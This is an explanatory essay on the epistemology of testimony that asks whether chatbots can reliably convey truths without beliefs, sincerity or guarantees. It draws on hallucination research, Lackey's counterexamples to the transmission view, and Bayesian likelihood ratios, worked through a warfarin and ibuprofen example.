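# Can a chatbot reliably pass on truths without sincerity, good faith or a guarantee?

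## Chatbots, testimony and the question of reliability

A chatbot is a computer program that replies in ordinary language to what a person types or says. Well-known chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that have learned the patterns of human writing from an enormous amount of text. People often ask chatbots factual questions, and *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) counts them as rivals to search engines for questions that need some interpretation and synthesis. Many of their answers are true, but some are false, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes of current systems in general, and a false answer often reads just like a true one.

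Nobody can guarantee that a particular chatbot answer is true, and philosophers dispute whether a chatbot can mean what it says, or even say anything in the way a person does. People still seem to learn from chatbots. Whether they really do depends on what a source needs before anyone can learn truths from it, which philosophers were debating long before chatbots existed.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

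In pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, developers cut a vast quantity of text into tokens, short chunks often only a few characters long. The model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After billions or trillions of examples, the model predicts text well, "much like a sophisticated autocomplete feature", in the words of *Notice On Model Training* (2024) from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The finished model has no access to the text it trained on. To answer a question, it treats the question as the start of a passage, picks a likely token, adds it to the end, and repeats.

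Pre-training rewards a model for matching what people wrote, which favors popular mistakes as well as truths that people often write. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that even a model trained on error-free text should be expected to produce errors. Their standard example is the birthday of an obscure person. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but nothing else in the text helps to predict such a birthday. The model has learned that a date belongs in that spot, so it produces one. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

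The proof compares a language model's errors in writing statements with its errors in judging them. Anyone can use the model as a judge by checking whether it gives a statement more than some threshold probability. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate in writing is at least about twice the error rate in judging, less some corrections that are small in the birthday case. So where the training text gives no way to tell a right date from a wrong one, the model will write wrong dates. Their rule of thumb for such arbitrary facts is that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

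In the second stage, post-training, human reviewers compare several responses to the same prompt, and further training makes the kinds of response they prefer more likely. Anthropic lists accuracy among the things for reviewers to consider, so this stage does push towards truth, at least where a reviewer can recognise it. But the reward depends on the reviewers' judgement, and they have other preferences too. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that they prefer responses that agree with them, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

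For mathematics and computer code, developers can replace the reviewer with an automatic check of whether the answer is correct. This is the closest that training comes to rewarding truth, but it works only where a program can do the checking. By contrast, nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On those tests, a model with a one in ten chance of being right scores better on average by guessing than by admitting ignorance.

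Many chatbots also search for documents before they answer, and the program adds the passages it finds to the text that the model continues. This helps a good deal when the passages are good, but they may be out of date, mistaken or about a different medicine. The model also still has to compose the answer, so it can misstate an accurate passage. Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also covers models that search.

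Nothing in this process compares the answer with a belief. Something like belief might still develop inside the model as a by-product, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites findings that larger models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. Developers can also aim for honesty. Askell and Carlsmith make it a goal for Anthropic's models in *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses in training, though the document's preface warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". A chatbot may therefore be accurate, and perhaps even honest, but the way it is made does not require it to be either.

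### Testimony, true belief and knowledge

Philosophers call learning from what others say testimony. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* uses the word for any case in which one person tells another something, not just for statements in court. People learn most of what they know about history and science this way, as well as their own date of birth. Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot's output counts as testimony, partly because the definitions were written with human beings in mind. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) starts from this difficulty. The neutral terms are "source", for whoever or whatever produces a statement, and "listener", for the person who forms a belief from it.

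Philosophers have long disagreed about when a listener may believe what a source says. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that trust must be based on experience, and that people believe witnesses because they have found that reports usually fit the facts. Thomas Reid replied that children trust before they have experience, and that nature gives human beings dispositions to tell the truth and to believe others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Hume's successors ask the listener for positive reasons to think the source reliable, while Reid's grant a right to believe unless the listener has a defeater, meaning an unanswered reason for doubt. Hume's successors have to explain why a traveller seems entitled to follow a stranger's directions with no evidence about the stranger, and Reid's have to explain why a reader who believes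 an anonymous blogger on the same terms seems gullible.

Hume's account of testimony fits chatbots more easily than Reid's. Reid's presumption of trust relies on people being truthful by nature, but a language model's tendencies come from training, so his followers need another reason to presume that a chatbot is trustworthy. Hume's followers can judge a chatbot by its track record, as they would any other source, but checking that record can mean relying on more testimony. A person who checks a chatbot's medical answer against a leaflet, for example, is trusting whoever wrote the leaflet. Critics of Hume have raised the same circularity objection about human testimony.

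Learning also requires more than acquiring a true belief. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether two medicines can be taken together, and gets it right, has a true belief but not knowledge. On the traditional account, which *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) takes as its baseline, knowledge also needs justification. The philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that justification isn't enough either, using examples of justified beliefs that are true by luck. Suppose a usually dependable chatbot misreads a page about a different painkiller, but what it prints about ibuprofen happens to be right. The user has good reason to believe it, but the belief is true only by luck, so it isn't knowledge.

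To rule out beliefs that are true only by luck, reliabilists require a belief to come from a process that generally yields true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. Internalists require the believer to have access to the grounds for the belief through reflection. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* argues that chatbots increasingly meet the reliabilist standard but fail the internalist one, and that passing on knowledge depends on the internalist standard. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a chatbot's accuracy and still disagree about whether anybody gains knowledge from it.

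In ordinary life people get by with a simpler test, which is whether an informant is competent and sincere. Competence ties the informant's beliefs to the facts, and sincerity ties the informant's words to those beliefs. A chatbot's words might depend on the facts with no belief in between, as a thermometer's readings do, or with none that anyone can confirm. The philosopher Edward Craig distinguished informants, whom people engage with as speakers, from mere sources of information such as thermometers. People ask chatbots follow-up questions, which they don't do with thermometers, and *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) observes that people treat chatbots as informants on matters of fact and analysis.

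### Ibuprofen and warfarin

Suppose a woman taking warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, has back pain and asks a chatbot whether she can safely take ibuprofen too. It answers that the combination raises the risk of bleeding.

That is correct. *A Model for Estimating the Risk of Gastrointestinal Bleeding* (Gomez‐Lumbreras, Tawfik and colleagues, 2026) reports that taking warfarin with a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), the family that includes ibuprofen, roughly doubles the risk of bleeding in the stomach or gut. For ibuprofen itself, the paper uses an odds ratio of 2.28 (95% confidence interval 1.71 to 3.03). In its equation, the risk for a patient of 65 or under with no other risk factor rises from a little under 2 in 100 on warfarin alone to about 4 in 100. A Danish study of 51,794 patients, summarised in *Prevention of Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Patients Receiving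 Direct Oral Anticoagulants*, found a similar doubling, but it covered anticoagulants and NSAIDs in general, so it is weaker evidence for warfarin and ibuprofen specifically. The NHS's *Cautions with other medicines* tells people on warfarin to speak to their doctor before taking ibuprofen.

The mistake is easy to make. Shops sell ibuprofen without a prescription, and *Shared Decision-Making for Drug-Drug Interactions* cites studies in which up to 24% of people on warfarin were also prescribed an NSAID. She could not learn any of this by examining the two packets, so she needs a source.

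Suppose she believes the answer and doesn't take the ibuprofen. Her belief is true, and she holds it because the chatbot produced that sentence. Very different systems could have produced the same sentence.

A chatbot might have nothing that anyone would call a belief about warfarin. Must a source believe what it states or, as some philosophers hold, even know it?

Another source prints a warning about every pair of medicines anyone mentions. It happens to be right about this pair, but it would have printed the same warning about a harmless pair. How often must a source be right, and over what range of questions, to count as reliable?

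If a company that sells its own painkiller ran the chatbot, every sentence about ibuprofen could be true while the risks of the company's product never came up. This raises the question of whether a source must mean well to pass on truths reliably.

A pharmacist who gave her the wrong advice would have to answer for it, perhaps to a regulator. If the chatbot had been wrong, it is much less clear who would answer for its statement, or whether anyone must.

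A final question is whether a source must understand the reason for a warning to pass it on reliably. Patient.info's *Can I take 200 and Warfarin together?* (2026) explains that both drugs thin the blood in different ways, so their effects add up, and that ibuprofen can also irritate the lining of the stomach and gut, where a bleed may then start. A printed table of forbidden combinations doesn't explain why they are forbidden, but it could still be right in every row.

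### Two kinds of guarantee

The guarantee a user might want before trusting a chatbot's answer could be either proof that the source cannot err or a promise by a person or company to take responsibility for any error. A pharmacist can make that promise without having such proof, and a program could come with the proof even if nobody had promised to take responsibility for it.

Kalai and colleagues describe a narrow machine that provably never errs if its database is right. It answers a fixed set of questions from the database, does sums with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else, including nearly everything people want to ask. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* reports a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid false output on all possible inputs. The two results are compatible because the proof concerns systems that answer every question, and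 the narrow machine declines to answer most of them.

How much a company promises is a legal and commercial matter. In a passage on personal data in its 2024 notice, which a newer version has since replaced, Anthropic wrote that it "cannot guarantee the factual accuracy of Outputs". It promised only a reasonable effort to correct wrong information about a person who asks. The woman with the bad back could not learn from the notice who would be responsible for a wrong reply about warfarin.

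### The thesis and its denial

In its strongest form, the thesis says that a chatbot needs no sincerity, good faith or guarantee to pass on truths reliably. If it states things much more often when they are true than when they are false, over a wide range of questions, then people can dependably learn truths from it. This holds even if the chatbot has no beliefs, intentions or understanding and comes with no guarantee of either kind. Marchal and colleagues state the core of this view in a footnote, where they say that on a reliabilist view, AI systems need neither an understanding of truth nor intentions to yield justified outputs, provided they reliably track the truth.

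The argument goes back to the three links. Belief and sincerity matter in a human informant because they are how the facts get into what the informant says. If the facts get there another way, the listener is no worse off. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a testifier could in principle be "a reliable robot lacking freedom", and such a robot could not choose to lie. Human sources don't come with a proof against error either, and a stranger who gives wrong directions will be long gone when the listener finds out. Marchal and colleagues are more cautious in their programme than in their footnote. Before calling a system trustworthy, they ask for more, including demonstrable competence, openness to being shown wrong, and what they call epistemically virtuous behaviour.

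The strongest denial that chatbots can give testimony would apply even to a chatbot that never made a mistake. Fricker (2023), in *Real and Fake Testimony*, calls the output of such systems fake testimony. She points out that letters, broadcasts and anonymous web pages all differ from the basic case of one person telling another something face to face, but each still originates with a human being. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, reach a similar conclusion by considering responsibility. They argue that asserting something is an action, and that only a moral agent can give reasons to others. If nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does, nobody can hold it to account for what it outputs either. On this view, someone who relies on a chatbot isn't taking anyone's word. They have at most a reading from an instrument, and need separate evidence that the instrument works.

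An opponent of the thesis can also argue that the chatbot's accuracy came from sincere people. People studied patients on warfarin, believed what they found and wrote it down in good faith, and the model trained on writing like theirs. Sincerity may therefore still be indispensable, but in the people who wrote the training data rather than in the chatbot.

One can accept much of both positions. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) denies that language models make assertions in the full sense, because assertion belongs to cooperative speakers engaged in a joint inquiry, but it allows that the models may transmit knowledge in some other way. A defender of the thesis could accept this and stop calling what chatbots say "testimony". The harder disagreement is over whether the woman who left the ibuprofen in the cupboard lacks anything that a pharmacist's word would have given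 her.

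## Whether a source must know or believe what it passes on

A pharmacist who warns a patient against taking ibuprofen with warfarin knows that the combination is risky, but a chatbot that produces the same warning may not know anything. Many philosophers have held that people can't learn something from a speaker's word unless the speaker knows it. If they are right and the chatbot doesn't know about the risk, the patient could learn of it from the pharmacist's word but not from the chatbot's.

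### The transmission view

That claim is half of what philosophers call the transmission view. It is the necessity claim that a listener knows something on the basis of a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it too. The other half is the sufficiency claim that if the speaker knows something, and the listener believes it on the speaker's word and has no defeater, the listener comes to know it too.

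Jennifer Lackey, the view's best-known critic, compares it to a bucket brigade, a line of people who pass buckets of water from hand to hand towards a fire. Nobody in the line can pass on water without first having some. *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission* (Graham and Bachman 2019) compares it to a bar tab, which a friend can pay for a drinker who has no money only if the friend has some. Defenders also appeal to memory. A person can't know something by remembering it unless they knew it earlier, and perhaps testimony works the same way between two people. But Lackey, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, thinks that memory can generate new knowledge as well as preserve old knowledge, which calls the analogy into question.

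Tyler Burge argued in 1993 that people who rely on a source's word for knowledge depend on the source having that knowledge. Robert Audi put it more bluntly in 1997: "Testimony transmits knowledge but does not, as such, generate it." Michael Dummett and Angus Ross wrote much the same. Alvin Plantinga remarked that this makes testimony "a second-class citizen of the epistemic republic", because it can spread knowledge around a community but never add to what the community as a whole knows.

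The sufficiency claim is the easier of the two claims to attack. Graham (2016), in *Testimonial Knowledge*, adapts a case from Robert Nozick in which a father visits his mother in hospital and tells her that her grandson is well. He knows that this is true today. But the boy has serious health problems, and if he were ill, the father would still say he was well, to spare her. So she can't learn from the father how the boy is.

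*Transferring Knowledge* (Graham 2000) gives another case, in which the speaker is not at fault. The army of a small country is planning a coup, and it bribes or threatens newspaper reporters to write that the president has been assassinated, whether or not he has been. Only Andy refuses, and he sees the assassination take place. Jenny happens to read his article, but she would have believed any of the other papers just as readily. Andy knows what he reports and wouldn't have reported the assassination if it hadn't happened, yet Jenny is right only by luck. Someone who asks the first chatbot they find a medical question, when most available chatbots are bad, is in Jenny's position even if that chatbot is excellent.

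Graham and Bachman point out that this casts doubt on the necessity claim. If a speaker's knowledge isn't enough for a hearer to gain knowledge, something else must also matter, and that other factor might be enough without the speaker's knowledge.

### A teacher who rejects her own lesson

Lackey's most famous counterexample targets the necessity claim. Carter and Nickel quote it in full in *On Testimony and Transmission*. Stella, a fourth-grade teacher, is a devout creationist who admits that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her and that she believes on faith alone. She also thinks teachers have a duty to present whatever the evidence best supports. So she prepares reliable notes from reliable books and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her. Stella doesn't believe it herself, so she doesn't know it either, on the usual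 assumption that knowledge requires belief. But the children seem to have learned it from her.

Christopher Green, who wrote the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on testimony, sets out three ways to defend the necessity claim against a case like this: deny that the children know, insist that Stella does know, or deny that the children's belief comes from her testimony.

Audi denies that the children know, arguing that Stella would deceive them if her job required it, which is an objection about good faith. Green suggests another reason for doubt, which is that pupils would be startled to learn that their teacher didn't believe her own lesson, much like guests whose host won't eat the meal he has served. They surely would be, but they might be reassured to learn that Stella agrees that the evidence favours what she taught them.

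Elizabeth Fricker and Paul Faulkner have a more theoretical reason to deny that the children know. They argue that taking someone's word means assuming that the speaker knows, and that a belief resting on a false assumption isn't knowledge. But people do sometimes seem to gain knowledge from a falsehood. Baggio, in *Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems*, uses an example from Ted Warfield. A man with a seven o'clock meeting looks at his watch, concludes that it is exactly 2:58, and infers that he isn't late. It is actually 2:57, but he still knows that he isn't late. According to Baggio, this is because he could have relied instead on "it's about 2:58", which is true and supported by the same glance at the watch. Similarly, a pupil who discovered Stella's creationism could perhaps replace "she knows this" with "she teaches what the evidence supports".

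Sebastian Kletzl found an ingenious way to defend the second reply, the initially implausible claim that Stella does know. A lecturer on Plato's *Parmenides* will often state Plato's claims without adding "according to Plato" each time, and everybody understands that the lecturer is reporting them. Kletzl reads Stella the same way. She is telling the class that, according to the experts, humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and she knows that the experts think so. Carter and Nickel object that pupils in a science lesson, by contrast, take their teacher to be stating facts, and that Stella knows this and doesn't correct them.

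The last reply is that the children aren't relying on Stella's word. Perhaps they treat a teacher's statements as signs that usually match the facts, just as people can learn to predict the weather from an animal's behaviour. Graham compares two psychologically identical pupils, one whose teacher believes the lesson and one whose teacher doesn't. If one is taking the teacher's word, so is the other, because the two cases differ only in what the teacher believes. So anyone who thinks that children ordinarily learn by trusting their teachers should think that Stella's pupils do too.

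### Errors that cancel out

Stella has the evidence and understands it, so she falls short of knowing only because she lacks the belief. A defender of the knowledge requirement can therefore retreat to Stephen Wright's slightly weaker one, which Stella meets. It requires only that the speaker has a justification for the statement and speaks on the basis of it.

It is harder to see how Bertha could, in another of Lackey's cases. After a head injury, Bertha can't help lying about the wild animals she sees. Her surgeon can't repair the damage, so he creates a second lesion that makes her misidentify animals in a way that exactly matches her lies. When she sees a deer, she believes it is a horse and, meaning to deceive, says she saw a deer. Nearly everything she says about wild animals is therefore true. She tells Henry that there is a deer near the trail, and he believes her.

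Bertha doesn't know about the deer, because she thinks it was a horse. She is plainly telling Henry something, so it is hard to deny that this is testimony. The remaining reply is that Henry doesn't know, which Green finds possible here. Green thinks that Bertha seems close to insane, and that Henry would have to know she was reliable before he could learn anything from her. But this requires Henry to have evidence about the speaker, as Hume's followers require of every listener. It doesn't require the speaker to know what she says. Henry could get that evidence by walking with Bertha for a month and checking what she tells him, though she would know no more about deer by the end of it.

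The case is so contrived that nobody should rely much on a gut feeling about it, but it is useful because it separates things that normally go together. Bertha has no true belief about the animal, no justification for what she says and no wish to inform anyone, yet what she says about it is still true.

Graham's example goes further. Alan lives in Malibu and tells his friend Eddie in Chicago, over the phone, that there are blue skies for miles. Alan's colour vision is inverted, so the sky looks yellow to him and he believes that it is yellow. His colour words are inverted too, so he says "blue" to mean yellow. Eddie hears "blue" and believes that the sky over Malibu is blue, and he would be right every weekend.

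Alan doesn't know that the sky is blue. Green suspects that Eddie doesn't know either, because Eddie would be alarmed to learn how the sky looks to Alan. But Eddie would be alarmed only if he didn't also learn about the swapped words. If he knew about both, he could go on trusting the weather reports as before.

The reply that this isn't testimony is much stronger here than it was for Stella or Bertha, because in his own language Alan asserted that the sky was yellow. Lackey would accept that reply. On her account, a listener gains testimonial knowledge because the speaker's *statement* is reliable, and Alan never stated that the sky was blue. Graham looks instead at how the listener understands the words. For him, it is enough for testimonial knowledge that Eddie wouldn't have taken Alan to be reporting blue skies unless the skies were blue.

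This disagreement matters for chatbots because their output may not state anything in the sense Lackey needs. Graham's account could cover them anyway, but Carter and Nickel observe that on his account even wind in the trees could pass on knowledge, provided that for some reason it wouldn't sound like a given sentence unless that sentence were true. Readers will disagree about whether this breadth is a strength or a flaw.

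### Machines without beliefs

Green's own counterexample is a speaker with no conscious experience, which philosophers call a zombie. He points out that a machine would do just as well, and his example of one is closer to ordinary life. A credit card company's computer calls a customer and reports, in a synthetic voice, suspicious activity on the account. If belief requires consciousness, the computer believes nothing and so knows nothing.

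Green thinks it is obvious that the customer can gain knowledge from the call, and it is hard to disagree. He finds it very implausible that the machine knows, though someone who thinks belief doesn't require consciousness could contest this. The best reply to Green is that the call isn't testimony, because testifying is an act, and a machine that can't know anything can't perform it. Green answers that if a human employee had made the call, the customer would have formed the same belief, with the same right to believe it, using the same ability, and would have noticed no difference. He sees no point in a separate category for beliefs that are so alike, but he admits that some people feel strongly that a testifier must be conscious.

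Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue instead that a machine can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the agents it deals with can sanction it. A language model that has only been pre-trained fails the first condition. Graham, in *Testimony as Speech Act, Testimony as Source*, argues that "testimony" has a broad sense, which covers every speech act of stating something, and some narrower ones, so part of the disagreement is about what the word means.

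The "not testimony" reply weakens the transmission view as an objection to chatbots. The necessity claim is only about testimony, so if a chatbot's answer isn't testimony, the claim doesn't apply to it, and the woman on warfarin may know about the risk of bleeding even though the chatbot doesn't. She would lack only the kind of knowledge people get by taking another person's word.

Baggio tries to close the gap between Stella and the machine by imagining HealthBot-X, a diagnostic system that has learned from medical literature and patient records and has no beliefs. Tom has had muscle weakness, chronic pain and episodes of paralysis for more than five years, and no specialist can say why. His partner enters his symptoms, scans and history. HealthBot-X suggests stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and recommends an antibody test for it. Tom's doctors come to believe the diagnosis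 on the basis of this output alone, and it proves correct.

According to Baggio, this case and Stella's have the same structure. In both, a source conveys information it doesn't believe, and someone forms a belief based only on that information, with some reason to accept it, such as the source's apparent reliability or authority. In both, that person gains knowledge, and Baggio argues that they can also gain understanding, which raises further problems. He then swaps the characters. HealthBot-X could teach Stella's lesson on evolution, and the children would learn as much. Stella could deliver Tom's diagnosis without believing it, if she could work with the medical data as the program does.

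It follows that someone who accepts Stella as a counterexample can't reject HealthBot-X simply because it has no beliefs. But Baggio stipulates that his system is reliable, and a real chatbot would have to be shown to be. Tom's case is also less clear than Stella's. The program suggested that he *might* have the syndrome and named a test that could settle the matter, so it isn't clear that the doctors knew the diagnosis before the test came back. The ibuprofen answer is a better example for Baggio's purpose because it is a flat statement and the woman has no test to run.

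Baggio considers the objection that HealthBot-X isn't testifying, and he thinks its most serious form is that people can't hold a program to any norms. He answers that people judge hearts by whether they pump blood reliably, though no heart follows a rule or deserves blame, and that they can likewise judge a diagnostic system by whether its output is accurate. But people can judge a thermometer in the same way. Baggio's standard shows how a chatbot could be a good or bad source, but the chatbot would need something more to be a testifier rather than an instrument.

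### Is the chatbot only a conduit?

A defender of the necessity claim can also say that the listener learns *through* Stella or the chatbot but not *from* them. Carter and Nickel give an example of a mere conduit. Rupert has laryngitis and a broken internet connection, so he has his eight-year-old son Ian telephone the provider and repeat the instructions aloud. Ian understands none of them. When Rupert fixes the connection, he has learned how from the person at the call centre, and Ian has only relayed the instructions. According to the conduit objection, Stella likewise only relays the content of her textbooks. In Tom's case, the true source would be the antibody test.

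Baggio has two replies, both taken from Lackey. The first is that the objection only moves the problem back to the textbook, which a creationist could have written. Pupils could surely still learn from it. The second is that if Stella had believed her lesson, everyone would have credited her with teaching it. Withholding the credit just because she doesn't believe it assumes what is in dispute. He adds that test data mean nothing until someone or something interprets them, and that the doctors would probably never have ordered the test without the program's suggestion.

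The first reply works against anyone who insists that the *immediate* source must know. The second is less effective, because a defender of the transmission view has argued that knowledge makes the difference rather than merely assumed it. Still, Stella does much more than Ian. She chooses her sources, judges what the evidence supports and puts the lesson into her own words.

Chatbots relay messages only some of the time. A chatbot that finds a page from a health service and repeats its warning is relaying a message as Ian does, though less dependably than a careful child would. When a chatbot answers from its training, it isn't relaying, because it has no message to repeat and may produce a sentence that nobody has written before.

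### Must someone earlier in the chain have known?

The conduit objection suggests a weaker rule that many defenders of transmission prefer. Perhaps the speaker needn't know what she passes on, so long as the first person in the chain knew it by some means other than being told. Dummett stated the rule this way, and Faulkner similarly answers that Stella merely passes on what others know. She doesn't know it herself, but someone at the start of the chain did.

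Graham devised a case to get around this. A creationist teacher who has become nearly an expert on fossils takes her class on a field trip and finds a fossil proving that ancient humans once lived in the area. She tells the children what it shows, though she doesn't believe it, and they become the first people to know. Burge replied in 2013 that the knowledge already existed, spread over the chain as a whole, since other people knew what such fossils mean and the teacher could read this one because of them. He compares it to a long mathematical proof that no single person fully grasps.

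Carter and Nickel then imagined a chain in which no one believes the result. A devout physicist observes a particle whose existence would refute one of his religious tenets. He publishes the finding without believing it, two equally devout physicists repeat the experiment and approve the paper, and Stella teaches the finding to her class. Burge could say that the chain collectively knows, but Carter and Nickel worry that this is dogmatic. People gain knowledge from some scientific instruments that give readings in ordinary language, and no one insists that the instruments know anything. Carter and Nickel ask why human testimony should be different.

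The obvious candidates for the first link are the people who wrote a chatbot's training data. In the ibuprofen case they look like good ones, since they include researchers who knew about the bleeding.

But training isn't much like a chain of people telling one another things. We can trace Stella's claim back from the class to her notes, to a book, to a biologist. Training adjusts the same weights in response to text by careful researchers, people who misremember their doctor's advice and people writing fiction. The warning may not have come from any particular text, in which case the chain has no first link. We can say at most that people who knew had a large part in shaping the model.

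The rule also fits new claims poorly. Suppose that a chatbot combines what people have written about two rarely prescribed drugs and warns against taking them together. If nobody had thought of this before, no one at the start of the chain knew that the drugs shouldn't be combined. Burge's collective version might still fit, because people knew how each drug works. Baggio's example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicted protein structures biologists had long been unable to work out. AlphaFold isn't a chatbot, and biologists already understood the physics of folding, but no person knew the structures before the program produced them.

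A more basic problem is that the rule is too easy to satisfy. Imagine a chatbot that learned from excellent medical texts but picks "safe" or "unsafe" at random when someone asks about a pair of drugs. It picks "unsafe" for warfarin and ibuprofen. The researchers at the start of the chain knew that the pair is unsafe, so the rule is satisfied, but the user has learned nothing. The researchers' knowledge helps her only if the answer depends on what they found. If the chatbot's answers reliably depend on those findings across many questions, it is hard to see what the researchers' state of mind adds for her, apart from explaining how that dependence came about.

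Defenders of the first-link rule can fairly insist on that last point, but it concerns where the accuracy came from. Someone using a reliable chatbot can learn from it without settling that question.

### Instrument, agent, group or reporter

If a chatbot isn't a testifier in the ordinary sense, what the woman needs in order to learn from it may depend on what other kind of source it is. At UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), John Greco compared four models of how people come to know things from generative AI, in which the AI is an external instrument, an artificial agent, part of an extended agent, or part of a group agent. He suggested that different models might suit different technologies.

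On the instrument model, the ibuprofen warning is a reading, like a temperature on a thermometer. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, describes Ernest Sosa's view that a user is entitled to believe a reading only if the instrument is reliable in the situation and the user has some non-arbitrary basis for assuming so, such as a run of good results or someone else's recommendation. The woman's belief about ibuprofen would then rest partly on her reasons for trusting the chatbot with questions about drugs. If she had none, she wouldn't be entitled to the belief, even if the chatbot is reliable.

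Ori Freiman doubts that this model suits chatbots. A thermometer's user has to turn the reading into a belief about the weather, whereas a chatbot's output is already a sentence. Iizuka proposes looking at the user instead of the machine. People who take an output at face value are treating the chatbot as a testifier, and people who interpret the output are treating the chatbot as an instrument. The woman treats it as an instrument if she thinks "it warns about everything, so this is probably a small risk", and as a testifier if she just believes the warning. The same chatbot can therefore be both, even for the same person.

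Users can also ignore what they don't believe, and Iizuka has a simple model of how much this helps. Let *a* be the probability that the chatbot's statement is true, and *b* the probability that the user judges it correctly, accepting it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a statement the user accepts is true is

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

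If a chatbot is right 60% of the time and a user judges correctly 90% of the time, this is 0.54 / 0.58, or about 93%. A knowledgeable user can therefore get mostly true beliefs from a mediocre source. But if the woman on warfarin knows nothing about drug interactions, her judgement is no better than chance, so *b* is 0.5 and the formula reduces to *a*. Her belief is then exactly as likely to be true as the chatbot's statement. Iizuka also warns that the cues people have learned to use to spot falsehoods in other people may not work on machines.

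The agent model would put the chatbot in the pharmacist's place. Marchal and colleagues describe language models as increasingly functioning as "epistemic agents", meaning entities that can pursue epistemic goals autonomously and actively shape what a society knows. Being an agent in that sense doesn't settle whether the chatbot knows anything. If it is a testifier, the transmission view applies to it fully, and the woman learns from its word only if it knows that the drugs are dangerous together. If Lackey or Graham is right, she needs only the right kind of reliability.

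An extended agent would presumably be the woman and the chatbot together, with the chatbot serving her as a notebook serves someone with a poor memory. On this model, the chatbot doesn't tell her anything, because the warning comes from part of her own extended means of finding things out. That might describe a doctor who has used and corrected the same system every day for a year, but it is much less plausible for someone with a sore back who asks one question.

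The group model helps a defender of transmission most. If the chatbot belongs to a group that also includes the researchers and the developers, then the group might know about warfarin and ibuprofen even though the chatbot doesn't, much as Burge thinks a chain can know collectively, and the warning would be the group's word. But the researchers never joined such a group, and possibly none of its members has ever seen the sentence the woman read.

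Ted Mark, at the same conference, treated a language model as a reporter of what some speaker would say in response to the prompt. On his account, a user is justified in believing an output under four conditions: the speaker must be an authority on the subject, the speaker must assert the claim in some utterance, the model must reliably report the content of that assertion, and the user must justifiably believe that the model does so.

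The ibuprofen answer does well on the first two conditions, since pharmacologists are authorities on bleeding and have published this warning. Tom's diagnosis fails the second, because no authority had said that he had stiff-person syndrome. Mark's proposal is close to Kletzl's reading of Stella, with the chatbot's flat statement standing in for "according to the experts", and it is open to the reply Carter and Nickel gave Kletzl. The chatbot's sentence was about ibuprofen and mentioned no expert. If the woman took it as a fact about the drug and never thought the chatbot was reporting what someone else had said, she would fail the fourth condition even if the warning matched a pharmacologist's word for word.

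## The difference between not blocking truths and tracking them

A machine that answers "yes" to every question is non-blocking, meaning that nothing in it prevents true statements from coming out. If the woman with back pain asks whether it is dangerous to take ibuprofen with warfarin, the machine prints "yes". If she asks whether the combination is safe, it prints "yes" again. One of these answers is true, and she could get a "yes" to any other truth in the same way. But she could also get a "yes" to any falsehood, so she learns nothing from the machine.

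A second machine answers "I don't know" to every question. It never makes a mistake, and she learns nothing from it either.

A listener needs a source that tracks the truth, which means that it states a claim much more often when the claim is true than when it is false. Stella's pupils could learn from her because she would have taught them something else if the evidence had been different. One argument for trusting chatbots is that a program without beliefs or motives has no reason to hide the truth, so its lack of sincerity can't get in the way. That may be so, but the same is true of a coin and of the first machine, so the argument doesn't show that a chatbot tracks the truth. The listener also needs the source to answer a useful share of her questions, which the second machine doesn't do, however low its error rate.

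### How much an answer should change a listener's mind

The likelihood ratio measures how well a source tracks the truth of a claim, *p*. It is how often the source states *p* when *p* is true, divided by how often it states *p* when *p* is false. The yes-machine affirms every claim, true or false, so its ratio is 1. A source that prints a warning about every pair of medicines has the same ratio. The silent machine never states *p*, so its ratio is undefined.

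Bayes' theorem gives the listener a simple rule for using the ratio. She starts with her odds on *p*, which are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and multiplies:

odds after the answer = odds before the answer × likelihood ratio

Suppose a chatbot affirms 95% of the true claims people put to it and 5% of the false ones. Its ratio is 95/5, or 19. If the listener thought *p* was as likely to be true as false, her odds go from 1 to 19, or a probability of 95%. But if she gave *p* only a 1% chance, her odds go from 1/99 to 19/99, or a probability of about 16%.

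Counting cases explains the second result. Among 10,000 claims with a 1% chance of being true, about 100 are true, and the chatbot affirms 95 of them. It also affirms 495 of the 9,900 false ones, or 5%, so only 95 of its 590 affirmations are correct. For an affirmation to raise the probability of such a claim to 95%, the chatbot would need a ratio of 1,881. If it still affirmed 95% of truths, it could affirm only about one falsehood in 2,000.

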